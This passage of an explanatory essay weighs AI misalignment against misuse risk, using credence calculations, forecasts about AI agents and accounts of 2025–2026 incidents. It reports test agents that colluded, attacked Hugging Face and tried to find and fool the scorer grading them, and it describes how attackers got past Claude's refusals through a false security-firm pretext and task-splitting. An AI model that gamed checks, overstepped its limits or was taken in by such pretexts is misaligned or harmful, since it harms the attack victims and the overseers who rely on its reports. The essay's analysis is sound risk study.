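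Ben can reasonably answer that this argument concerns systems that developers reward for getting things done, so a company might avoid the problem by training a system only to answer questions. But the company would have to judge whether the answers are right by something other than their effects. If it rewarded an AI medical adviser for how healthy patients were a year later, the adviser might learn to exaggerate a danger so that patients would take their pills. It would still only be answering questions, but it would be choosing its answers for their effects.

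### Predicting people who have goals

Developers first train language models to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text, and a good prediction often depends on somebody's goals. To continue a letter from a prisoner planning an escape, for example, the model needs to infer what the prisoner wants, what he knows about the guards and what he would try next. The continuation may contain a very good escape plan. The same model will produce a good plan for keeping the prisoner in if the next document is a memo from the prison governor.

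This is the idea behind simulator theory. According to *Simulators vs Agents*, the introduction to a 2025 series of posts, language models simulate patterns in text, which can include the goals and reasoning of human-like agents. Those goals may drive the output even if the underlying model has none. In the prison example, the model would complete the prisoner's letter as readily as the governor's memo, whereas an agent that wanted the prisoner to escape would sabotage the memo.

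The theory makes the choice between tools and agents less clear. A predictor by itself looks like a tool, but companies then train it to continue conversations as a helpful assistant would, and connect it to software that carries out the assistant's decisions. If the assistant decides to delete a customer's files and the software deletes them, the customer loses the files whether the model wanted that or was predicting what such an assistant would do. The same model can also be a tool in one conversation and behave as an agent in the next. Ben therefore can't forecast how common agents will be by counting the systems that developers designed as agents.

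*Simulators vs Agents* points out that a model may behave safely because it is simulating something safe, without being aligned itself. It could then become dangerous by simulating something else, such as a deceptive character. This could explain why models running the simulated hedge fund often drifted after reading a weaker agent's record, since a record of bad decisions usually continues with more of them. Such a system is less likely to pursue one hidden purpose for years and more likely to change its purpose because of something it has read.

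It is unclear how much of this applies to the most capable models of 2026, because companies also train them heavily on results. Such training favours planning, as it did for the warehouse robot. *Simulators vs Agents* itself predicts that real systems will combine the properties of tools, agents and simulators in proportions that depend on their training. If so, developers have some choice about how agentic their systems become, through what they reward in training as well as which products they sell.

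### Whether language models have consistent values

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether values had already appeared in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair several times and in both orders.

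The researchers then gave every outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ, and chose the numbers that best reproduced the model's answers. The predicted chance that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts a difference into a probability using the normal, bell-shaped distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose x about 92 per cent of the time.

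The utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the travel assistant's. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. Shah's objection has less force here. Some utility function fits any complete history of behaviour, but Mazeika and colleagues used only two numbers per outcome to explain choices among 124,750 possible pairs, and those numbers could have failed to fit the choices.

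Some results suggest that the models do more than rank outcomes. In each of 20 small scenarios, different starting situations led to good endings with different probabilities. One might do so 70 per cent of the time and another only 20 per cent. Larger models tended to value the starting situations according to where they led, as if they were means to an end. This effect disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. The largest models also named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time in answer to open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire.

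Some of the values were ones no developer would have chosen. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less favourable to futures in which someone had reversed their preferences, though Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that current models actively resist such changes. More reassuringly, larger models tended to rate outcomes lower if they involved an AI gaining power by force.

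The figure for lives needs care. The researchers did not find it by offering GPT-4o ten lives for one. They fitted a curve to its answers for each country,

utility of saving N lives = a × ln(N) + b

and worked out where the curves matched. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (difference in b) / a. With a difference of 2.3 and an a of 1, the rate is ten to one. It is also ten to one if the difference is only 0.23 and a is 0.1. A model that took little notice of the number of lives could therefore appear to have an enormous bias because of a slight preference for one country.

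A more serious objection is that the main results concern models' stated preferences. A restaurant guide can rank 500 restaurants consistently without having goals. Models are trained on a great deal of writing by people who think peace is better than war and a long life better than a short one, so a model that predicts such writing well should give consistent answers whether or not it has goals. In the most direct challenge, Zhou and Ackerman found that models with stable rankings did no better work when it served outcomes they ranked highly.

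*Utility Engineering* is therefore good evidence that consistent evaluations can develop without anyone designing them, but much weaker evidence that models will act to bring about what they rate highly. The training route might close this gap, because a system that learns to plan could start to use evaluations it already has. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new situations. Carol could take that as a sign that even unintended values are fairly easy to correct.

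### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to obtain secret data from a target program by exploiting a particular weakness, but some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face.

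Scientific American reported that the agents' aim was to get hidden answers to the test. METR, whose investigators examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, concluded otherwise. The agents had already found a way to work out the answer to any task, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for not using the intended weakness. They aimed to find out how the scorer worked and then fool it. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had.

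METR used an AI model to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 were labeled as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, 66 as having a broader interest in shared computers or login details, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, so the figures are rough.

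The simplest interpretation is that the agents pursued an assigned goal too far. Nearly everything METR describes served the aim of passing the tests, directly or indirectly. One agent that had organised much of the work apparently gave up on Hugging Face when the search found nothing connected to the test, although its record ends soon afterwards. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from humans rather than from automatic checks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but did not come from a model developing malicious goals of its own.

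But OpenAI had not assigned the goal that the agents pursued. It had asked them to exploit a particular weakness, and they tried to get a passing score without doing so, like a student who finds an exam question impossible and breaks into the examiner's office to read the marking scheme. Many of the agents recognised that this was not what they had been asked to do. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks.

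The agents also had some limits. One refused to join the attack because the attack was malicious. Another asked the group about emailing a researcher to request access to some data. A third vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the second agent obeyed. Such scruples rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent alerted a human.

The agents' willingness to help one another is the hardest part to explain as an assigned goal. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and some risked failing so that the others could learn about the scorer. Agents whose runs were about to end passed on their work. One agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run early for an experiment, reasoning that its own chances were already close to zero. Nobody had told them to cooperate. Training might have rewarded something similar,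 or the models might have been continuing a familiar human story about a team in trouble, as simulator theory would suggest. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by giving the same models impossible tasks, telling them to report any task they could not do, and making it clear that nobody would score the results. If the models stopped looking for the scorer, their aim would seem to have come from the task, whereas if they kept looking, a high score would seem to be a goal of their own. METR could not run new tests on the main model, so the question remains unsettled. The most likely explanation on present evidence is that training had made the models pursue high scores in general and the test gave them a particular score to pursue.

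The incident is better evidence for instrumental convergence than anything available to Hadshar in 2023, when she found no public example of an AI system seeking power in a misaligned way. Two-thirds of the labelled agents were generally interested in access to computers, which is useful for many goals. The agents also kept up a shared effort for days, with different agents taking over as others finished. Hägele and colleagues expected AI failures to look more like industrial accidents, but this one involved a good deal of planning.

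OpenAI had built these systems to act for long periods and had told them to break into software. Their behaviour therefore does not show that a system built only to answer questions would develop goals, and it weakens Ben's forecast less than it might seem to. It does show that agents can acquire aims their developers did not assign, which is a bigger problem for Carol. She could reply that OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards and that most of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests never joined in. But her ranking depends on agents being easy to align, and a fairly small loss of confidence in that would change it.

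## Forecasts and designs in which powerful AI is not an agent

Several researchers have described futures like the one Ben expects, in which AI answers questions or does limited jobs and people decide what happens. They make up to three claims: that agents will be rare, that people do not need them, and that nobody should build them. Only the first claim directly lowers an estimate of misalignment risk. The other two can lower it only if developers or governments accept them and act differently. Similarly, a doctor who believes that nobody needs cigarettes and that companies should not sell them may still expect a billion people to smoke, and would then have no reason to lower a forecast of lung cancer.

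### Tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities. People kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The institute wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent agent goals compatible with human ones. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI.

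Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Nothing in the program would lead it to trick a driver into taking a route they dislike. In his description, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the code that acts.

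Karnofsky thought tools should be the "default picture" of advanced AI, because nearly all existing software could run as a tool. He thought people could do without agents, since a tool would be extremely useful and could even help them work out how to make an agent safe. He also thought it would be reckless to launch an all-powerful agent without experiments, and he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety.

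Karnofsky's beliefs were very close to those of the hypothetical Ben. He was more pessimistic about aligning a powerful AI agent than many people who feared one, yet he thought the institute's work would probably prove irrelevant.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that much software already acted without asking for approval. Cars apply stability control themselves instead of suggesting it to the driver, and factory robots do the moving themselves instead of advising workers how to move. Gwern's argument about the cost of keeping a person involved extends this point. Karnofsky had anticipated that people might build agents to gain power before their rivals did. He thought anyone willing to launch an untested agent would also ignore a theory of safe goals, so he proposed security measures to prevent such launches. He did not directly compare misuse with misalignment,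 but his answer implies that the remaining danger comes largely from reckless or power-hungry people.

Yudkowsky's more serious objection was to the first step, the calculation. A plan with 20 steps and ten options at each step has 10²⁰ possible versions, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. A useful planner therefore has to judge which plans are worth considering. For hard problems, it may also have to invent new methods. Yudkowsky pointed out that researchers took about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are always enough to solve a Rubik's Cube, and to write a program that could find such solutions.

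The second step is also harder than it sounds. If someone asks a chess program why it recommends a move, the full answer may be billions of sequences of moves. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence that it says will cure a cancer, the doctors may have no way to check the claim themselves, so they would be approving a plan they did not understand.

*What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that the danger comes from searching for a powerful plan, whether or not the system that finds the plan also carries it out. A search finds whatever scores best, so if a city asks for the cheapest way to end traffic jams and the scoring leaves out something residents care about, such as keeping their local shops open, the winning plan may sacrifice it. Leaving out the code that carries out the plan gives people a chance to review it, but this helps only if they can spot the problem.

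Chess programs are a good reply to the strongest version of this objection, because they search far better than any human and their plans have no worrying effects outside the game. It is harder to know which useful tasks are like chess. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, and Yudkowsky discussed this in a 2021 online dialogue. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that a system could become superhuman at proving theorems without being an agent, partly because a computer can check a formal proof. He considered science more dangerous because people have to judge the results, the system has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it may have to plan experiments, which means searching for actions with particular consequences. Analysing data from a particle collider that the system had neither built nor run would fall somewhere in between.

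Ngo replied that a system would lack abilities that its training did not reward. If developers trained it on experiments lasting hours or days, it might understand the results very well but lose track of what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky doubted that such limits would hold. He said that an AI that only ever drives red cars is still very close to being able to drive blue ones. He also cited a language model that worked on passages about ten times as long as those in its training.

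Later developments support parts of both positions. The OpenAI model that refuted a conjecture in geometry did difficult mathematics without any visible goal of its own. But companies now deliberately train models to do long tasks, which many customers pay for and Ngo's forgetful scientist could not do.

Karnofsky's forecast that tools would be the default has therefore held up poorly, but his claim that people can do without agents looks right for some kinds of work. Even for that work, a good planner makes it easy to build an agent, and someone might do so out of malice or just because they are in a hurry. In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky described a system that plans only for hypothetical situations as "one line of outer shell command away" from a dangerous one.

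The distinction also explained less of the disagreement about AI than Karnofsky had expected. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), written for Open Philanthropy, he says he had thought it might well explain why so few relevant experts worried about alignment. As he got to know AI researchers, he stopped believing that they had a strong reason of this kind, and concluded that no established field had expertise in the question. A researcher who seems unconcerned about misalignment might share Ben's view of agents, or might never have thought much about misalignment.

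### Comprehensive AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) proposed replacing the single all-purpose planner with many services that would each do a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a part. One service would develop new services, so together they could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could. Some services would themselves be agents, such as a self-driving car, which plans and acts, but only to complete a journey.

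Suppose a bicycle company uses an AI service to forecast how many bicycles of each type it could sell. Its managers then ask a design service for a frame that weighs less than 1.5 kilograms and costs less than $200. The service spends an hour on the problem, returns ten designs and stops. Another service looks for flaws, the managers choose a design, and a purchasing service buys the metal within a fixed budget. If the company later needs its manuals in Korean, a development service trains and tests a translator. The company benefits from very capable AI, though no service is trying to make the company succeed.

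The managers will not understand every design, so they depend on the service that looks for flaws. Suppose one design in 100 is dangerous and the company uses two such services, each of which misses one dangerous design in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one design in 10,000 will be dangerous and get past both, but if they always miss the same ones, one in 1,000 will. Drexler therefore recommends that these services have different knowledge and roles, and no memory of earlier exchanges that could help them cooperate against the user.

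Drexler also has an answer to the problem of the medical adviser that exaggerates to make patients take their pills. Developers could score advice by what would happen if the client followed it, and give no credit for persuading the client. This training would not reward a design service for overstating its case. He concedes that competition might still favour services whose advice is appealing but wrong.

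Drexler thinks services would also learn more efficiently than a single agent that improves itself. If 100,000 self-driving cars each drive for an hour a day, they collect more than 11 years of driving experience daily. Their maker can pool this experience to train better software, then test it before sending it to every car. A car that learned only from its own journeys could not compete. AI could speed up AI research in the same way, with many specialised systems contributing and no single system rewriting itself.

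Carlsmith's imaginary company, in which several programs together replace the chief executive, shows the main weakness of this proposal. Suppose the bicycle company adds a short program that runs every Monday. It collects the sales figures, requests plans from the services, chooses the one with the highest predicted profit that passes the safety checks, and sends out the tasks. The services themselves are unchanged, but together with the program they now plan and act to increase profit. The whole system passes the test that Kenton and colleagues applied to the mouse, because if customers began to prefer electric bicycles, it would start making those.

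Drexler accepts much of this. He writes that there is "no bright line" between agents and other systems, and that connected services might develop risky agent-like behaviour without anyone intending it. He sees a particularly difficult problem in systems that people deliberately build to pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. But he denies that every collection of services amounts to one agent. Services from competing suppliers need not share an objective, and people can inspect the work at the divisions between services.

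He also argues that competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. The calculation for the shop's refunds helps to show when he would be right. Suppose reviewing the bicycle company's plan for the next quarter costs $5,000 of the managers' time. One plan in 20 contains a mistake that would cost $1 million, and the managers catch half of these. The review saves an average of

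0.05 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $25,000

so the company should keep it, even though the shop would stop reviewing refunds. If better AI reduced the mistakes to one plan in 200, the saving would be only $2,500 and the review would no longer pay for itself. Human control of strategy is therefore safer from competition than control of routine work, but only while people catch enough expensive mistakes.

Drexler mainly claims that agents are unnecessary. In his 2019 report, he expected AI services to reduce the benefit of building general-purpose agents, but he warned that the services could also make such agents easier to build. Looking back in 2023, he wrote that language models had surprised him by combining so many abilities in one system. He still thought that companies mostly adapted these models to particular tasks, as he had predicted. But general agents now seemed easier to build than he had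 thought, and he considered their development likely.

Drexler expected AI agents, but he thought the main threat would be "actions by misaligned humans", through irresponsibility, the pursuit of power or malice. This is broader than misuse, because an irresponsible person may intend no harm. He ranks agents as a lesser threat because he thinks highly capable services will already exist when dangerous agents appear, and could help people monitor and manage them. His ranking therefore depends on the agents being containable, and evidence that they were common would not necessarily change it.

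### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, does not expect agents to be rare. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues warn that the leading companies are "increasingly focused on building generalist AI agents". They propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it.

The Scientist AI proposal divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the actions available to a system) and goal-directedness. A burglar in prison may have the skill and the desire to open a safe, but he lacks the affordances. A locksmith may have the skill and the tools, but no goal of stealing. Scientist AI is meant to be intelligent, with as few affordances and as little goal-directedness as possible.

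The design has two parts. One produces theories that could explain the available observations, and the other answers questions by weighing those theories according to their probabilities. Suppose asthma cases have risen in a town. The system gives a 50 per cent probability to pollution from a new factory, 30 per cent to a bad year for pollen and 20 per cent to a change in how doctors diagnose asthma. A council then asks whether closing the factory would reduce cases by a quarter. If the chance is 80 per cent under the first theory and 5 per cent under each of the others, the answer is

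(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.05) = 0.425

or about 43 per cent. The system does not gain anything if the council closes the factory.

Bengio and colleagues contrast Scientist AI with models trained to imitate people or please them. If thousands of people write that a herbal tea cures asthma, a model that imitates them learns to write the same thing. Scientist AI would have to explain why they wrote it, and one possible explanation is that they are mistaken.

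The same system could screen the actions of agents that other people had built. The agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the probability was too high. Suppose the shop's coding assistant wants to delete some old files. Scientist AI is 99 per cent sure that they are spare copies, in which case the chance of serious harm is 0.1 per cent. If they are the only copies, the chance is 60 per cent. The average is

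(0.99 × 0.001) + (0.01 × 0.6) = 0.007

or 0.7 per cent, so a rule that blocked anything above 1 per cent would allow the deletion.

An average can hide an unlikely theory that predicts a high chance of harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio and others, 2024) explores a more cautious method, which searches for such theories among those that are still plausible and uses them to calculate an upper limit on the risk. If the shop counted a theory with a 1 per cent probability as plausible, it would use the 60 per cent figure and block the deletion. This protects the shop if that theory is true, but it would also block many harmless actions. Someone has to decide how unlikely a theory must be before the system can ignore it.

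The strongest objection is that a good enough Scientist AI would contain most of what an agent needs. A user could ask which action would make the most money, take that action, report the result and ask again. A simple program could do the same without the user. Bengio and colleagues can reply that the goal would then come from the user, and that the system would have no reason of its own to mislead anyone. That is an advantage over an agent with a hidden objective, but it would not stop a careless company from turning the system into an agent. Asking for the best action also again raises Yudkowsky's worry about searching for powerful plans. The design would therefore need controls on who could use it and for what.

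It is also unclear how much science a system can do without choosing experiments. Gwern's example of the engineers testing a seal shows how much a system can gain by choosing its next test. Scientist AI could recommend a test and leave people to perform it, though this would be slower. A pharmaceutical company might accept the delay more readily than a software company that runs thousands of tests a day.

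In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop this kind of AI. Bengio and colleagues claim that people can get most of the benefits of AI without agents and should avoid building agents. Their 2025 paper was a proposal, so it could not show that Scientist AI would match agents at the work companies want done. They hoped to persuade developers and policymakers to take the safer path, and would have had no need to if they expected agents to be rare anyway.

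Ana could accept both claims and still rank misalignment first. Her credences in the incentives and alignment premises are each 0.8, which gives a 10.3 per cent chance of catastrophe. Suppose she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that Scientist AI will succeed so completely that her incentives credence should fall to 0.1. Her overall credence in that premise becomes

(0.75 × 0.8) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.625

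and her estimate of the risk falls only to about 8 per cent. It would have to fall below 3 per cent for her to rank misuse first, so she would need to be more than about 80 per cent confident that the alternative would succeed. Showing that a safer design is possible is much easier than making her that confident that companies will choose it.

Bengio's position does not imply that misuse is the greater danger. He and his colleagues write that the risks of uncontrolled agents range from "misuse by malicious actors" to a possibly irreversible loss of human control. If everyone adopted Scientist AI, misuse could well become the greater danger, because someone could still ask it how to make a pathogen more infectious. But that would result from following Bengio's advice, and he warns that companies are doing the opposite.

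### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a forecast closer to Ben's. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained under human control. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species. They use "normal" as a description of present AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

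Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends on the difference between inventing a technology and using it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and change how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Before a hospital can safely adopt a new diagnostic system, its staff have to test it on their own patients, learn when it fails and decide who is responsible for the results.

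Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do more and more of the work, not just answer questions, and people's jobs to consist increasingly of controlling it. A company can control a system without approving every action, by limiting its permissions, watching for unusual behaviour, auditing its records and stopping it automatically if something goes wrong. In this future, systems that plan and act could be everywhere, but very powerful agents that nobody could stop would be rare. The growing use of agents since 2025 is therefore weaker evidence against their view than against Karnofsky's forecast.

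The prediction affects more than one step in Carlsmith's chain. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a badly misaligned system would get far enough to cause a catastrophe. They argue that a system that took its instructions so literally that it would wreck the world to make paperclips would also do absurd things when sent to buy a box of them. Its owners would discover this long before they gave it control of anything important. People who fear misalignment reply that a capable system might behave well until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as a problem for engineers to study, and consider catastrophic misalignment speculative.

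They would also put most of the defences against misuse outside the model, such as in email filters and web browsers. Nothing in a request for a persuasive email shows whether the sender is a marketing department or a criminal trying to steal passwords. Training a model to refuse such requests would block honest customers and still miss many criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to have good AI too, so that a software company can find its own weaknesses before an attacker does.

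"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, systemic (or structural) risks such as job losses, entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance and the concentration of power are "far more important" than catastrophic ones, including catastrophic misuse. Someone who expects humans to keep control of AI will therefore rank misalignment lower, but will not necessarily rank catastrophic misuse higher.

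The strongest objection is that the most dangerous uses of AI might not depend on adoption by the rest of the economy. An AI laboratory can give its newest agents to its own researchers on the day they are ready, without asking a hospital or a bank to change anything. If those agents made AI research much faster, very capable systems might exist before society had much practice at controlling the earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the limits also apply to research, because many abilities can improve only through real-world experience, which people have to collect at a safe pace. That seems right for medicine, but it is much less reassuring for software and mathematics, where a laboratory can test an answer on its own computers.

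In November 2025 they published the essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with researchers who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research accelerates rapidly and humans may lose control. The two sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that it would stop being one if such systems were developed and adopted soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research.

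"Unsolved" is weaker than "very hard", so the two sides could still give different credences to Carlsmith's alignment premise. But their continuing disagreement was largely about how soon such systems would arrive and whether people would keep control of important decisions. Both sides agree that AI must not control critical systems, but that is a recommendation, and they can still disagree about whether companies and governments will follow it.

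## How agents change the risk of misuse

In the numerical example, Ana, Ben and Carol all put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misuse at 3 per cent, although Ana and Carol expect strong incentives to build agents and Ben does not. Using the same figure kept the arithmetic simple but implied that agents make only misalignment more dangerous. Agents can also work for criminals, spies and would-be dictators. Someone who becomes convinced that agents are coming may therefore have to raise their estimates of both misuse and misalignment risk, and which risk ranks higher will depend on how much each estimate rises.

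### What an agent adds

A swindler after pensioners' savings could ask an AI tool for a persuasive letter, but he would still have to find the addresses, answer the replies, keep up hundreds of false friendships for months and move the money. If he hired people to help, one of them might refuse or go to the police. An agent could do the work for him, supplying labour he can't afford, skills he never learned and more persistence than he has. The main limits on the harm he could do would then be how much computing he can pay for and whether the agent refuses, rather than his own time and ability.

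*Risk Areas*, a web summary of Shah and colleagues' report, lists several ways AI could make misuse worse. It could give people expertise they lack, help them avoid detection, and change threats faster than institutions can adapt. It could also automate harmful work, so that one person can hurt many more people. A tool that only answers questions could provide much of the expertise, but automating harmful work depends much more on agents.

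### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

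People chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. In one example from Anthropic's full report, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. If six minutes of review were enough for two and a half hours of work, one person could supervise about 25 such jobs at once.

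Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the attackers told it that it was helping a legitimate security firm test defences and divided the operation into tasks that looked harmless separately. Claude reported finding passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its findings.

Outside experts doubted several parts of this account, and some questioned how independently Claude had worked. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that the operation looked like a hybrid of AI and human direction, and that existing automation could have been similarly efficient. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, conceded part of this in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered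 hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that people had built the software around Claude, which was the hardest part. He also said the same operation would have taken a team of about ten without Claude.

Others complained about the evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other organisations recognise the attack. Klein replied that the company had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had really speeded up. The analyst Jeremy Kirk said in Information Age's *World's first large-scale cyberattack executed by AI* that he wanted to hear from one of the targets. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, questioned the motive. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack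 paper mounts* reports that he told an alarmed US senator that the senator was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors.

The exact percentage matters less than how many skilled people the attackers would have needed without Claude, and Klein's figure of ten is the only estimate available. Even if it is right, a state can hire ten hackers, so the campaign shows that agents can save a powerful attacker labour. It provides little evidence of how much agents would help people who could never have assembled such a team.

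### Less skilled attackers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every kind of attacker the company investigated between December 2025 and August 2026. A politically motivated hacker and several people seeking money each attacked multiple victims in campaigns that Anthropic thinks would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. One criminal group broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all the work.

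Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. But there is some evidence from outside the company. Teiss' *Claude attacks expose rise of autonomous hacking* describes OALABS research on a relatively low-skilled attacker who used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to examine targets, analyse stolen data and write code.

A larger study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), gives a more mixed picture. It examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, and scored each from 0 to 100 for how dangerous AI had made its user. The share scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Users' technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation (0.28² = 0.078). GTG-1002 scored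 100, although it used about as many attack techniques as dozens of medium-risk users. Guru and colleagues think it stood out because its agent linked the stages of an attack.

The rise may partly reflect better detection, as the researchers acknowledge, and the study includes only people whom Anthropic caught. Most of them used Claude mainly to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious code. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. The typical wrongdoer in the study therefore still used AI much like a tool, even though 80 per cent had access to an agent through Claude Code.

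### When misuse overtakes misalignment

Ana's estimates were 10.3 per cent for misalignment and 3 per cent for misuse. If the arrival of agents doubled her misuse estimate to 6 per cent, she would still rank misalignment first, but she would rank misuse first if it quadrupled the estimate to 12 per cent. Two people who agree that agents will be common and hard to align can therefore still disagree about which risk is greater, because they may disagree about how much agents increase the risk of misuse.

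Her estimate covers futures without agents too, so misuse would have to become considerably more than 3.4 times as likely in the futures that do have them. Ana's credences give a 52 per cent chance (0.65 × 0.8) that people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to do so. As a simplification, this can stand for the chance that agents become common. If the risk of a misuse catastrophe is 3 per cent without common agents and k times as high with them, her overall estimate is

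(0.48 × 3%) + (0.52 × 3% × k)

which exceeds 10.3 per cent only if k is greater than about 5.7. The table shows what happens to all three people if k is 6.

| | Chance that agents become common | Misalignment | Misuse | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 52% | 10.3% | 10.8% | Misuse, narrowly |
| Ben | 6.5% | 1.3% | 4.0% | Misuse |
| Carol | 52% | 1.3% | 10.8% | Misuse |

Ben and Carol previously had identical estimates. They still rank misuse first, but Carol now thinks it is nearly three times as likely to end in catastrophe as Ben does. Expecting agents has made her more worried about AI, even though she is confident that people can align them.

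Nobody knows the right value of k. The attacks that Anthropic reported were mostly data theft, and even ten times as many thefts might add almost nothing to the risk of an existential catastrophe. Some catastrophes also depend on things an agent on a computer cannot supply. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that making a biological weapon takes laboratory equipment and practical experience that most would-be attackers cannot get, although capable robots could change this. Agents might matter more to a would-be dictator. He now needs thousands of soldiers and officials who could resign rather than carry out his orders, and machines could replace some of them.

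Defenders will have agents too. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data from its investigation of GTG-1002, and cites the value of such work as a reason to keep developing these models. If agents helped defenders more than attackers, k could be below 1. The balance may differ between kinds of attack, because a company can repair its software overnight if an agent finds a weakness, while vaccinating everyone in a city takes longer.

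### Whether misuse and misalignment remain separate

In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo questions whether misuse and misalignment can be told apart, which any ranking of the two risks assumes. When AI systems were tools, a person did the harm with the system's help, but misusing an agent mostly means telling it to do something by itself. After that instruction, Ngo argues, the events may look the same as if the agent had decided to do harm without being told.

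Ngo supports this by pairing technical problems of misalignment with similar problems of misuse. Monitoring what AI systems do, to catch misalignment, requires much of the same equipment as monitoring what users ask for, to catch misuse. An AI that behaves well until it sees a chance to take power resembles one with a backdoor that a saboteur has hidden, because certain inputs drastically change the behaviour of both. An AI that sends another a secret message to corrupt it poses much the same problem as a person who tricks an AI into ignoring its rules.

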